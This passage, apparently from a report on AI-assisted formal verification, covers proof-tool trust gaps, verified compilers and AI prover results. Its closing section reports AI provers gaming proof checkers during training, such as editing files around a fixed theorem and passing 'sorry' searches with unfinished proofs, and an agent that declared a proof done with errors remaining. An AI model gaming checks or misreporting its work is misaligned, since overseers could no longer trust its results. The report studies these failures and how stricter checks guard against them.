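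The instructions programmers give the extractor can cause bigger problems. Rocq builds its basic natural numbers by applying a successor function repeatedly to 0, so an extracted program would represent 200 as a chain of 200 objects. For speed, programmers often tell the extractor to use OCaml's built-in integers instead. On most computers these have 63 bits and wrap to negative values above about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. The theorem about (lo + hi)/2 remains true in Rocq, but the OCaml program can return a negative midpoint.

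Monniaux and Boulmé give a similar example in which a Rocq program declares a number `size` with a proof that it is less than 10. The programmer tells the extractor to take the number from OCaml, where it is 11. Extraction discards the proof, so nothing detects the contradiction, and the program can reach a case that Rocq has ruled out. They also show that an OCaml function with a hidden counter can return different results for the same input, even though Rocq has proved the results equal. CompCert's developers avoid assuming anything in Rocq about what their OCaml functions return.

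### Translating Rust into Lean

Charon reads a Rust program from inside the compiler and translates it into a simpler intermediate language, which Aeneas then turns into Lean functions. Lean functions cannot change memory, so if a Rust function lends out an entry of a list for writing, the Lean version returns both the entry's current value and a function that takes a new value and rebuilds the list. This works because Rust's ownership rules prevent other code from using the list while the entry is on loan.

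Each translated function returns one of three results: `ok` with a value, `fail` if the Rust program would stop with an error, or `div` if it never finishes. Adding 200 and 250 as 8-bit numbers gives `fail`. The wording of the theorem then matters a great deal. Compare these two statements about the faulty midpoint function, both for lo ≤ hi:

1. The function returns `ok r`, where lo ≤ r ≤ hi.
2. If the function returns `ok r`, then lo ≤ r ≤ hi.

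Statement 1 is false, so nobody can prove it. Statement 2 is true, because every call that overflows returns `fail`. But a release build of the Rust program doesn't check for overflow by default, so it returns 97 for 200 and 250 despite a proof of statement 2. A proof of statement 1 for the correct formula would rule out overflow, so builds with and without the check would return the same result.

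Verus's translation into formulas must also be correct, and tools of this kind do have bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) mentions fifty bugs that fuzzing led developers to fix in Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs.

### The zkEVM pipeline

The Ethereum Foundation funds several teams to verify zkEVMs, which are programs that run Ethereum transactions and produce a short cryptographic proof that they ran them correctly. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the transactions. A mistake in a zkEVM's arithmetic could invalidate every such proof. As part of this project, Klaus and colleagues applied their pipeline to eight pieces of Rust code from two libraries, translating some with Aeneas and the others with Hax.

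One of their theorems concerns `fold_step`, which combines two values of a polynomial into one value of a smaller polynomial. The calculation takes 13 arithmetic operations on 64-bit numbers, modulo a prime p. If all the inputs are less than p, and p² is at most 2⁶⁴ − 1, the product of any two inputs fits into 64 bits. Klaus and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, no operation overflows and the result matches an independent mathematical definition. This theorem is of the first kind above, so the build settings don't matter.

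However, `fold_step` is not the production code. The library's function, `fold_matrix`, works for many kinds of numbers, and Aeneas could not translate it. Klaus and colleagues rewrote its mathematical core as `fold_step`, which handles only 64-bit numbers. They describe the two as equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only `fold_step`. If someone later changes `fold_matrix`, Lean will still accept the proof.

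They treat Lean's kernel as the trust boundary and guard against translation errors by limiting what they translate. With Hax, they translated only functions with bounded loops and no side effects, because an outside analysis had found differences between some Rust programs and their Hax translations. They do not cover `unsafe` Rust and recommend other tools for it.

The AI prover Aleph proved two theorems about another function, which determines how quickly to shrink a polynomial. Both have the form of statement 2 above. This is harmless here because in one theorem the function caps its result at the maximum, and in the other a precondition rules out overflow. Four more theorems about the function were still unfinished in May 2026.

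The outside analysis, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), came from Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, the firm in dispute with Hax's maintainer, Cryspen. It covers translations from Rust to F⋆ rather than Lean. Kobeissi wrote five deliberately insecure cryptographic programs that compile, pass their tests and go through Hax without a warning. In some, the F⋆ version behaves differently from the Rust code, and one of these depends on how the programmer compiles it. Others exploit unproved assumptions. The examples show that someone could hide a flaw this way, but not how often honest programmers run into one.

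Testing can find such differences with little effort. Ganguly and colleagues, who also used Aeneas, ran each Rust program and its Lean translation on the same inputs and kept only programs whose outputs matched. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 passed this and every other stage. The other 311 include some where the Rust was wrong or Aeneas could not translate it, so not all of them are translation errors. Comparing outputs would have exposed the faulty midpoint function only if the test inputs included numbers large enough to overflow.

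Some projects can verify their code without rewriting it first. According to the Lean slides, Microsoft's SymCrypt team uses Aeneas on Rust code as its software engineers wrote it, including processor-specific code.

### Verified compilers and the seL4 binary

CompCert translates most of the C language into assembly code. Its main theorem, proved in Rocq, is that if compilation succeeds and the C program has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the C program. Donaldson gives its size as 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 6,000 of these are the compiler, 4,000 describe the programming languages, and 32,000 are the proof. Users don't have to trust the proof, only that the descriptions of C and assembly language are accurate.

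Some of CompCert's most complicated decisions need no proof. For example, an ordinary OCaml program chooses which variables to keep in the processor's registers, and a verified checker then confirms the choice is safe. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists other unverified code that has to be right: the parts of the front end that handle some less common features of C, the step that expands shorthand instructions into real ones, and the rules for calling code from other compilers.

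CompCert also has industrial users. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes the use of CompCert to compile control software for nuclear plants. The software's developers strictly avoid any CompCert extension that the compiler's proof doesn't cover.

Candle's developers wrote their checker in CakeML, which has a compiler proved correct down to machine code. CakeML's developers ran the compiler on its own source inside the HOL4 proof assistant, which gave them a theorem about the compiler's own machine code. A companion tool translates HOL4 functions into CakeML and produces a proof for each translation, so nobody has to trust an extractor.

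The seL4 team used an ordinary compiler and checked its output instead. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein describe the method:

1. One tool uses a detailed formal model of the ARM processor to turn the machine code into a graph of simple steps, and proves that the graph is accurate.
2. Another tool turns the verified C code into a graph of the same kind.
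3. SMT solvers, including Z3, prove that each function in the machine code gives the same results as the matching C function.

This worked for all 9,500 lines of C in the earlier proof when the team compiled them with the standard compiler GCC at a low level of optimisation, and for most of them at a higher level. The proof leaves out the hand-written assembly and the code that controls the hardware. Because of the third step, seL4's binary proof also relies on solvers' `unsat` answers. seL4's developers have to repeat the check for each new binary, unlike CompCert's developers, whose single theorem covers every program.

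### lean-zip

lean-zip is the AI-written Lean version of the compression library zlib. De Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes how Claude produced it with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it and then proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it behaves the same way, was still in progress in February 2026. The main theorem is, in simplified notation:

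`decompress (compress data level) = ok data`

The theorem's 1 GiB limit on the data came from how Claude built the proof. By June, a limit chosen by the user had replaced it.

The theorem covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced. A compressor and decompressor could both deviate from the zlib standard in the same way and still satisfy the theorem, although they would probably fail zlib's tests. The theorem also doesn't limit the time or memory that the program uses.

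*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in April in which a Claude agent tested a copy of lean-zip. The theorems and documentation were removed from the copy so that the agent would not give up on code it knew had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and the reading of ZIP and tar archives. It also wrote 48 test files based on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs it found four inputs that crashed the program, and it traced the crashes to two bugs.

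The first was in Lean's runtime, in the code that reserves memory for an array of bytes. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, using the extra 24 for information about the array. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read much more data into them. This is the same mistake as in the faulty midpoint function. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it if the file listed the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.29.1, dated 14 April, report a fix that makes the program stop with an out-of-memory error, along with checks on similar calculations.

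The second bug was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. The code accepted the size stated in the file without comparing it with the file's actual length, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. An attacker could use this to make a program unavailable to its users, which is called a denial of service. The standard unzip program does check the size.

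Supporters of verification point out that more than 100 million runs produced no memory errors in the Lean code itself. The agent, which did not know about the proofs, called the code one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed. Critics can reply that a tiny file crashed a program that de Moura had presented in March with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

The critics are right about the slogan. It was accurate for the compression and decompression functions as Lean defines them, but a user who opens a ZIP file runs much more code. The supporters' evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the fuzzing tested for crashes and memory errors, which the round-trip theorem doesn't cover. Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary programs, verified or not. To learn what the proof added, someone would have to fuzz an unverified Lean version of zlib in the same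 way and compare the decompressed data with the originals.

### Where earlier studies found the bugs

Csmith generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues compiled these programs with several compilers and compared the results. *QED at Large* (2020) reports that they found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, and none in the verified parts of CompCert.

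Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert's front end, which was unverified at the time. They also found that CompCert could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing below −32,768. CompCert's description of the processor omitted this limit, so the proof was valid for the processor as described but not for the real one. In this case the assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted. After CompCert's developers made repairs, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong code and found none. Since every other compiler they tested had errors in its optimisation passes, this is strong evidence that the proof made a difference.

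Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, files and other software | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
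| Verified protocol code | 0 |

Some of the 11 bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. For instance, one proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the program used a protocol that can deliver duplicates. One of the tool bugs made the build system accept a program after the prover had crashed.

Later studies found more bugs in similar places. Monniaux and Boulmé report that most of CompCert's known bugs were in the steps that expand and print assembly instructions, and none were in the verified parts. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined a C library that Amazon had already verified and found serious errors in the specifications. In one case, a faulty stand-in for a function hid another error. Amazon's engineers then audited that library and several related ones.

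*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose developers advertise formal verification. Nine of the 13 were in unverified code, almost the same proportion as Fonseca's 11 out of 16. One of the nine mixed up byte order on some computers and caused real decryption failures in a part of Signal. These researchers knew where the unverified code was and may have searched it harder, which would inflate both figures. Csmith's results don't have this possible bias, because it tested CompCert as a whole.

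### Side channels and hardware faults

Cryptographic code can leak a key through its running time. In his essay, de Moura imagines an AI that rewrites a security library and adds a branch that depends on bits of the secret key. Every test passes, but trying to prove that the code takes the same steps for every key would expose the mistake.

Proving that source code is constant-time isn't enough, because a compiler can add a branch without changing any result. CompCert's original theorem covers what a program outputs but not how long it takes. In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, Gilles Barthe and colleagues (2020) modified CompCert and proved that the new version also keeps constant-time programs constant-time. Their model covers the program's branches and the memory addresses it uses, but not speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before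 it knows whether the program needs them. The Spectre attacks of 2018 used speculative execution to extract secrets.

Processors can also be faulty. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. These cores sometimes gave wrong answers without warning. No proof about software can prevent this, as Fetzer argued, but operators can run important calculations twice on different machines and compare the results.

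### How far each route could be closed

Rocq programs come closest to having a complete chain of proofs. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) describes how a program can pass through MetaRocq's verified removal of types and proofs, then the CertiCoq compiler, and finally CompCert, which produces assembly code. This route avoids both the ordinary extractor and OCaml. The programmer would still have to trust the assembler, the linker and any unverified support code.

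For Lean, one option is to write the slow parts of a program in assembly language and prove that they match the Lean definitions. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt to do this using AI and an existing model of ARM processors. It worked for tiny functions, which the Lean program could then call, but neither the author nor the AI models could extend it. One of the ARM model's own examples, which counts the 1s in a binary number, needed more memory than the computer had. Another group is developing Kraken, a Lean model of the x64 processors in most desktop computers and servers. Even if these projects succeed, someone will also have to verify the runtime, where the lean-zip overflow was.

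Programs verified with Aeneas or Verus still go through the ordinary Rust compiler. Checking each finished binary, as the seL4 team did, would avoid having to verify the compiler. Developers would also need to prove that the tool's version of the program matches the Rust source, unless they proved the specification directly for the binary. Google DeepMind's proof about Signal covers compiled code, which suggests that AI has made such proofs practical for much larger programs.

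CakeML's developers have extended their chain into the hardware by proving that a processor called Silver runs CakeML programs correctly. The proof ends at the circuit's written design, so users still trust the tools that turn the design into a physical chip, and the chip itself. Silver is also much simpler than the processors in ordinary computers.

None of these improvements would have prevented the crash in lean-zip's archive code. A verified compiler and runtime would have run that code exactly as Claude wrote it, with no size check. To prevent the crash, someone would have had to specify how the program should handle a file whose stated size is wrong.

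## How much real software AI systems can verify

Proving that lean-zip's archive code, Lean's runtime and the Rust compiler are correct would once have taken specialists years. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. AI systems now finish some large proofs in days or weeks, but the results vary widely with the program and how much people prepare.

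### How an AI prover works

An AI prover is a language model connected to a proof checker. The model proposes a proof, reads the checker's error messages and tries again. If a goal is too hard, the model splits it into smaller statements, called lemmas, and proves those first.

EasyProver, which Ganguly and colleagues presented in October 2026, works this way in Lean. It uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model with no extra training:

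1. The model receives a theorem whose statement it cannot change. It can inspect the current goals and search for existing lemmas.
2. It tries several tactics at once and sees only the one that works. In one example this reduced about 30,000 tokens of output (the short pieces of text that a model reads) to about 30.
3. For a hard goal, it starts copies of itself to work on a lemma or a different strategy. Each copy begins with an empty memory and can start further copies.
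4. A copy returns a proof, a counterexample or a partial result. The parent decides what to try next without waiting for the other copies.
5. When a complete proof appears, the system rechecks it against the original statement.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and failed attempts soon use up that limit. The copies of the model avoid this by returning a finished lemma without the failed attempts. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies in one run.

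One program that EasyProver worked on puts the numbers at even positions of a list in increasing order and those at odd positions in decreasing order. The theorem says nothing about the order. It says only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the same length. The program has 67 lines of Rust and six loops, and EasyProver split the proof accordingly:

1. The first loop separates the numbers into two lists. After i numbers, one list has (i + 1)/2 of them and the other has i/2, both rounded down. After five numbers, for example, the lists have three and two.
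2. The inner loops of the two sorting steps swap numbers but never change the length of a list.
3. The outer sorting loops therefore don't change it either.
4. The last loop takes numbers from the two lists in turn. The counts from step 1 show that it never reads past the end of either.
5. Together these lemmas prove the theorem.

The finished proof file has 336 lines, about five for each line of Rust.

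### EasyProver's results

EasyProver settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, the set of small Lean programs described earlier. When VERINA appeared in 2025, the best model proved 4.9% with one attempt per task. EasyProver also settled 597 of the 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a set of verification conditions from real software, similar to the formulas Verus sends to Z3. The best score in the paper that introduced NTP4VC was 3.0%, with eight attempts per task.

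"Settled" means Lean accepted either a proof of the statement or a proof that it is false. A perfect score on VERINA therefore doesn't mean all 189 programs meet their specifications. For NTP4VC, there were 588 proofs and 9 refutations.

Ganguly and colleagues then built AEGIS to find out what EasyProver couldn't do. It uses the Rust programs they had translated with Aeneas and 11,533 statements that another AI agent wrote about those programs. They sampled 2,000 of these statements, excluding those that random testing had refuted and those meant to be false. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each statement and proved 1,054, or 52.7%.

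These tasks are harder because the programs are closer to real code. VERINA's programs are written directly in Lean, where a number can be any size. For a translated Rust program, the prover must also rule out overflow. The translation turns each Rust loop into a function that passes along all the variables the loop changes, and each write to a list into a step that rebuilds the list. One of the unproved statements is only that a merge sort finishes without an error. The program has 66 lines, but its translation has eight loops whose positions in the list depend on one another.

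The success rate also depended on the kind of statement. EasyProver proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases, such as an empty list, but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts, which are the closest to what a Verus user writes after `requires` and `ensures`. The 31.0% figure is therefore a better guide to how EasyProver would do on ordinary code in half an hour. It may understate EasyProver's ability, because some of the statements it failed to prove may be false, and it refuted none of them.

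The median proof is 104 lines long. The longest is 1,167 lines and compares two runs of a 55-line Rust program. That is about 21 lines of proof per line of code, which is roughly the ratio for seL4 and more than most programmers would write to verify a practice problem.

### Whether solver-backed tools still lead Lean

In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of more than 12,000 tasks for vericoding, their term for having a model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. But each tool had different tasks, so easier problems could explain some of the gap.

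Zhao and colleagues removed this difference in ALGOVERI by writing matching specifications of 77 classical algorithms for all three tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the checker accepted the program and a second AI model confirmed that it used the right algorithm:

| Model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | One, with 15 rounds of repair | 40.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
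| GPT-5.3 Codex | One, with 8 rounds of repair | 42.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Ten, with 15 rounds of repair each | 28.6 | 10.4 | 14.3 |

Dafny is well ahead in every row, but Verus beats Lean only with Gemini. Since Dafny and Verus both rely on Z3, the solver can't fully explain Dafny's lead. Dafny programs can use whole numbers of any size and don't have to manage memory, which makes them easier to write and to prove correct. In Verus, Gemini was still making syntax and type errors after 15 rounds, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of Verus programs in its training data. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that don't exist. Better models and a lemma search tool can fix both problems, and neither is a limit of the checkers.

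These scores are now out of date. Ganguly and colleagues report that EasyProver settled all 77 ALGOVERI tasks in Lean. Their result is not directly comparable with the table, because they count refutations and do not require a second model to approve the algorithm. Still, the argument that Lean is too laborious for AI has lost most of its support.

Results in Verus vary just as much. *VeruSAGE*, a study by Chenyuan Yang and colleagues in December 2025, took 849 proof tasks from eight real systems already verified with Verus. The best combination of model and supporting software completed more than 80% of them, and over 90% of a separate set of proofs that human experts had not yet finished. The best of the ten models that Xie and colleagues tested on competitive-programming problems proved 13.8% of the programs correct, and produced a specification, program and proof together for only 6.8%.

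The systems in *VeruSAGE* are more complicated than competition problems, but their developers had already chosen the definitions and split the work into lemmas. Proving a single lemma in an operating system may be easier than verifying a short program with no lemmas provided. The 80% may not apply to new systems, since choosing the lemmas is a large part of verifying them.

### Two projects with Signal's code

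It cost less than $500 for an AI tool to verify a library that Signal uses. Inc. Russia reported that the tool took half a day to do a job that had taken three specialists five months, but mistakenly said that it had verified Signal's protocol. Google DeepMind's work on the protocol was a separate project that took four weeks.

The half-day project comes from *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026). Their system, CryptoProver, worked on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the elliptic-curve arithmetic that programs use to agree on secret keys. Other developers had already verified the library in Verus. Sun and colleagues removed the proofs and internal specifications and had Claude Fable 5 write new ones. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. The new proof had about half as many lines as the human one and was organised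 quite differently, which suggests that the model did not simply reproduce the original from memory.

However, people supplied the specifications of the library's public functions, a set of trusted mathematical facts and the order in which to prove the modules. The original developers had to work out much of this themselves. Their five months also measures calendar time, not hours worked. Sun and colleagues therefore say the two figures are not directly comparable. They had also tuned CryptoProver on this library, spending $1,452 on runs of an earlier version.

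They made two more runs for comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, also finished the proof, but it took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55. Fable 5 without CryptoProver's supporting software stopped after 7.4 hours, at a cost of $1,117.17. It reported that the proof was done, but seven errors remained. Using Fable 5 instead of the older model mainly saved time, but Fable 5 finished the proof only with the supporting software. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact costs could easily change on a second try.

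CryptoProver also verified a Rust implementation of ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, in 15 minutes for $4.14. Nobody had verified this implementation before, so CryptoProver had no earlier proof of it to imitate. Before the run, people wrote a formal version of the published standard, which probably took much longer than 15 minutes. Neither result covers the code's running time.

DeepMind's project used Lean. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that AI agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the verified program is a small command-line tool that uses Signal's library to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The proof does not cover the rest of the library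 or key generation. Predictable keys would let an attacker read messages even if all the verified code were correct.

The theorems cover the privacy of messages sent before and after an attacker briefly gains access to a device, assuming the underlying ciphers are secure. To test the system, the researchers put two old bugs back into Signal's code. In both cases the agents proved that the resulting program was insecure, which is better evidence than failing to find a proof of security.

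DeepMind has not disclosed the cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Earlier verification of parts of Signal's code also helped the agents, so the four weeks are a poor basis for estimating what a company would pay to verify a program from scratch. ETV Bharat quotes DeepMind as saying such work has historically taken expert teams years.

### Moving CompCert to Lean

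The first version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years of work over five years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed a team of AI agents that moved the current version's verified core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The parts they moved have 149,038 lines in the original Rocq. The agents proved all 4,908 statements on their list, using only Lean's three standard axioms.

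The expert sent the agents 1,071 messages. Only three gave technical direction, and most of the others organised the work. Translating a proof is much easier than inventing one, because the original already contains the definitions, the lemmas and a working argument. But it isn't mechanical, because Rocq's tactics don't exist in Lean, and Lean could not directly express the infinite sequences of events that CompCert uses to describe programs that never stop.

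The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. When other agents compared the result with the original, they found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`, which is trivial to prove and has nothing to do with the compiler. Lean had compiled these files without errors. If the agents had gone straight on to the proofs, they would have "proved" more than a thousand empty theorems and then built on them. As proofs take less work to produce, this kind of audit becomes a larger share of the total work.

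Other teams are working on a similar scale. Microsoft has released verified Rust code from SymCrypt, with specifications and Lean proofs, for the hash function SHA-3 and for ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes the project. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic and a company called Theorem have also reported using AI to find vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Finding a vulnerability is useful, but it requires much less than proving that none remain.

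Most of this list is cryptography and compilers, so we can't infer from it how quickly an AI could verify a billing system or a web browser.

### Upkeep when the code changes

A proof covers one version of a program. When seL4's developers added interrupts and support for ARM's memory system to an early version, writing the code took several months and repairing the proof took 1.5 to 2 person-years. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but Inc. Russia reports that Apple's engineers are cautious about updating it because checking each change takes so long.

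A team that can replace the whole proof for $467 doesn't need to keep the old one tidy, and can have an AI write a new one for each release. Long proofs are also less of a burden, as long as the checker can process them in a reasonable time. Sun and colleagues, however, call the upkeep of AI-written proofs an open question.

Wang and colleagues provide some of the first direct evidence. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the programs that CompCert produces run faster, while keeping the proof that the compiler is correct. They did this once with the Lean version and once with the Rocq version:

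| | Lean | Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| Modified compilers that built with a complete proof | 106 | 40 |
| Reduction in running time, 29 small programs | 11.7% | 2.3% |
| Reduction in running time, ten larger tests | 6.9% | 2.2% |

In both Lean and Rocq, the model changed a large verified program dozens of times in a day and repaired the proof each time. This is remarkable given how much work changes to seL4 took. Lean's advantage over Rocq is less certain, because each was run only once and the two compilers already differed slightly in speed at the start.

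This experiment is also the easy case for maintenance, because the theorem stayed the same. A faster compiler still has to preserve the meaning of C programs, but when customers want a program to do something new, someone has to change the specification as well.

### Whether cheap proofs favour small kernels

Z3 fills in proof steps that people would otherwise have to write. When an AI writes those steps instead, a Lean proof can be many times longer than a Verus proof without requiring much human effort. If verifying curve25519-dalek in Lean cost ten times as much as CryptoProver's run in Verus, the bill would be about $4,700, far less than three specialists earn in five months. For a library that protects millions of people's messages, that seems a small price for removing Z3 from the trusted base. Zhao and colleagues similarly predict that better models could bring the assurance of a small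 kernel to ordinary software.

The main counterargument is that automation saves work for an AI too. The model doesn't have to write the steps that Z3 finds, so it should be able to verify more code with the same budget. EasyProver failed on almost half of the AEGIS statements, so proofs about realistic code are still hard enough for this saving to matter. On the hardest part of curve25519-dalek, however, giving Z3 more time didn't help, and both Claude models succeeded only after they split the proof into smaller lemmas. Lean users can also call a solver through tactics such as lean-smt.

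A team that moved from Verus to Lean would no longer have to trust Z3, but it would still rely on a translator and the Rust compiler. Cheap AI-written proofs offer more when they also remove that reliance, as DeepMind did by verifying machine code directly. That took millions of lines of Lean, far more than any team would write by hand for one small program. The strongest economic case for a small kernel is that AI makes such a guarantee about machine code affordable, which it rarely was before, even with a solver's help.

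## Checking proofs from an AI that may exploit the checker

Many AI systems that write these proofs were trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A proof checker is a good scorer because it is fast, needs no human grader and rejects nearly all wrong proofs. But if the checker has a flaw, an attempt that happens to exploit it gets the same score as a real proof, and training makes the model more likely to exploit the flaw again.

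### Why training finds flaws

Models that write code are usually rewarded for passing a set of tests, which they can sometimes do without solving the task. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which the model could access copies of the answers. It used them in 12.33% of its attempts at one set of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Ganguly and colleagues argue that proofs make better rewards because a proof covers every input and takes little compute to check.

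*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) presents a method that uses Lean to score both the whole proof and each tactic in it. Like many current methods, it compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same theorem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard theorem and Lean accepts one, which gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The average reward is 1/16, so the accepted attempt scores 15/16 above average and the others score 1/16 below. Training then strongly reinforces whatever the accepted attempt did, even if it exploited a bug.

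Exploits therefore help a model most when it cannot find a valid proof. Some training problems contain false statements because of formalization errors, and only an exploit can "prove" those. The tasks that Ganguly and colleagues generate also accept a disproof, so a model can solve a problem with a false statement without an exploit.

A rare exploit can quickly become the method a model uses most. Suppose valid methods succeed in 20% of attempts, an exploit always succeeds, and the model starts by using the exploit once in 10,000 attempts. If each round of training multiplies the odds of using the exploit by the ratio of the two success rates, which is five, the exploit makes up 24% of attempts after five rounds and 61% after six.

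Skalse and colleagues proved a more general result in 2022, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. An imperfect reward is unhackable if raising a model's score on it can never lower the model's score on what the developers want. If the possible behaviours include every small variation on some behaviour, the only unhackable rewards are trivial ones and those equivalent to the real goal. With a finite set of behaviours, a useful unhackable reward usually exists. The theorem shows that a model could exploit an imperfect reward, but not that training will lead it to do so.

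### What models have done

The Chinese company Meituan saw such a takeover while training a Lean prover. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, report that the share of accepted proofs suddenly shot up around the 80th step of training. The flaw was in the software around Lean, not in the kernel. It checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything else in the file. The researchers added a stricter check, went back to step 80 and resumed training. They then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

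| Outputs that passed | Flawed reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| Stricter check also finds no cheating | 286 | 499 |

The model with the flawed reward looked 42% better under the old checks but produced 43% fewer valid proofs, so the exploit had displaced real proving ability as well as inflating the score. The repair was incomplete. 203 outputs from the other model still passed the old checks and failed the new one, possibly because training had resumed from about the point where the surge began.

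Leonardo de Moura has said that AI companies' systems sometimes try to exploit Lean's checker. Little else is publicly known about how often this happens inside the largest companies. OpenAI's models found three of the kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed in August 2026, but it is unclear whether the company was searching for bugs or came across some of them in training.

Thorough checks take a lot of computing time at the scale of a training run. In Ganguly and colleagues' system, a Lean process that has already loaded Mathlib checks an attempt in about 0.2 seconds, while loading the libraries afresh takes tens of seconds. A million attempts would take about 56 hours at 0.2 seconds each, but more than seven months at 20 seconds. Their system uses the fast process during the search and a full check for the finished proof. A company could similarly run a full check on a sample of rewarded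 proofs. That check is best kept out of the reward, because the model would otherwise learn to exploit its flaws too, and the company could no longer use it to measure how much cheating the reward had missed.

### Honest and malicious proofs

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones by what the author might do. An honest author is trying to create a valid proof, so the proof and its tactics may contain mistakes but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. A malicious proof contains code written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs and programs in the malicious category.

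A model can exploit the checker without having bad intentions. A few simple checks are enough for proofs that a person writes in good faith, but a model rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted might regularly exploit an obscure kernel bug, as Meituan's model did with the flaw in its reward. Until someone has looked at the output, the user has no reason to assume that it doesn't exploit the checker.

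The advice in Lean's manual has changed as AI has improved. An earlier version reserved the strictest check for "high risk scenarios" such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. The current version adds "unaligned AI" to that list. It also recommends the strictest check whenever a proof may be malicious, and its definition of that case covers all unreviewed AI output.

### Four levels of checking

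The manual describes four checks, each stricter than the last:

| Check | What it adds | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | The imported libraries, including that they use no unsound axioms |
| `#print axioms` | Finds unfinished proofs and extra axioms in everything the theorem depends on | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
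| `lean4checker` | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that bypassed it | The format of the stored files, and that no code has tampered with the computer or the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator | Protects against deliberate attacks | The sandbox, Comparator itself, the trusted statement, and that no bug affects every kernel used |

The check marks are enough for everyday work, but they also appeared on Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Listing the axioms the proof used showed that it was bogus.

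AI provers have produced similar cases without being asked to. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) audited proofs of university competition problems by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The model's developers had already reported that it exploited a fault in an old version of Lean. Some proofs compiled and passed a text search for `sorry`, the word that marks a gap, but their lists of axioms showed that they were unfinished. The audit removed 4 proofs with 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128. When a search program used Lean's verdicts to decide which approaches to pursue, the audit removed 11 and 19. The paper does not attribute the increase to the search, although one would expect such an increase if optimisation favours exploits.

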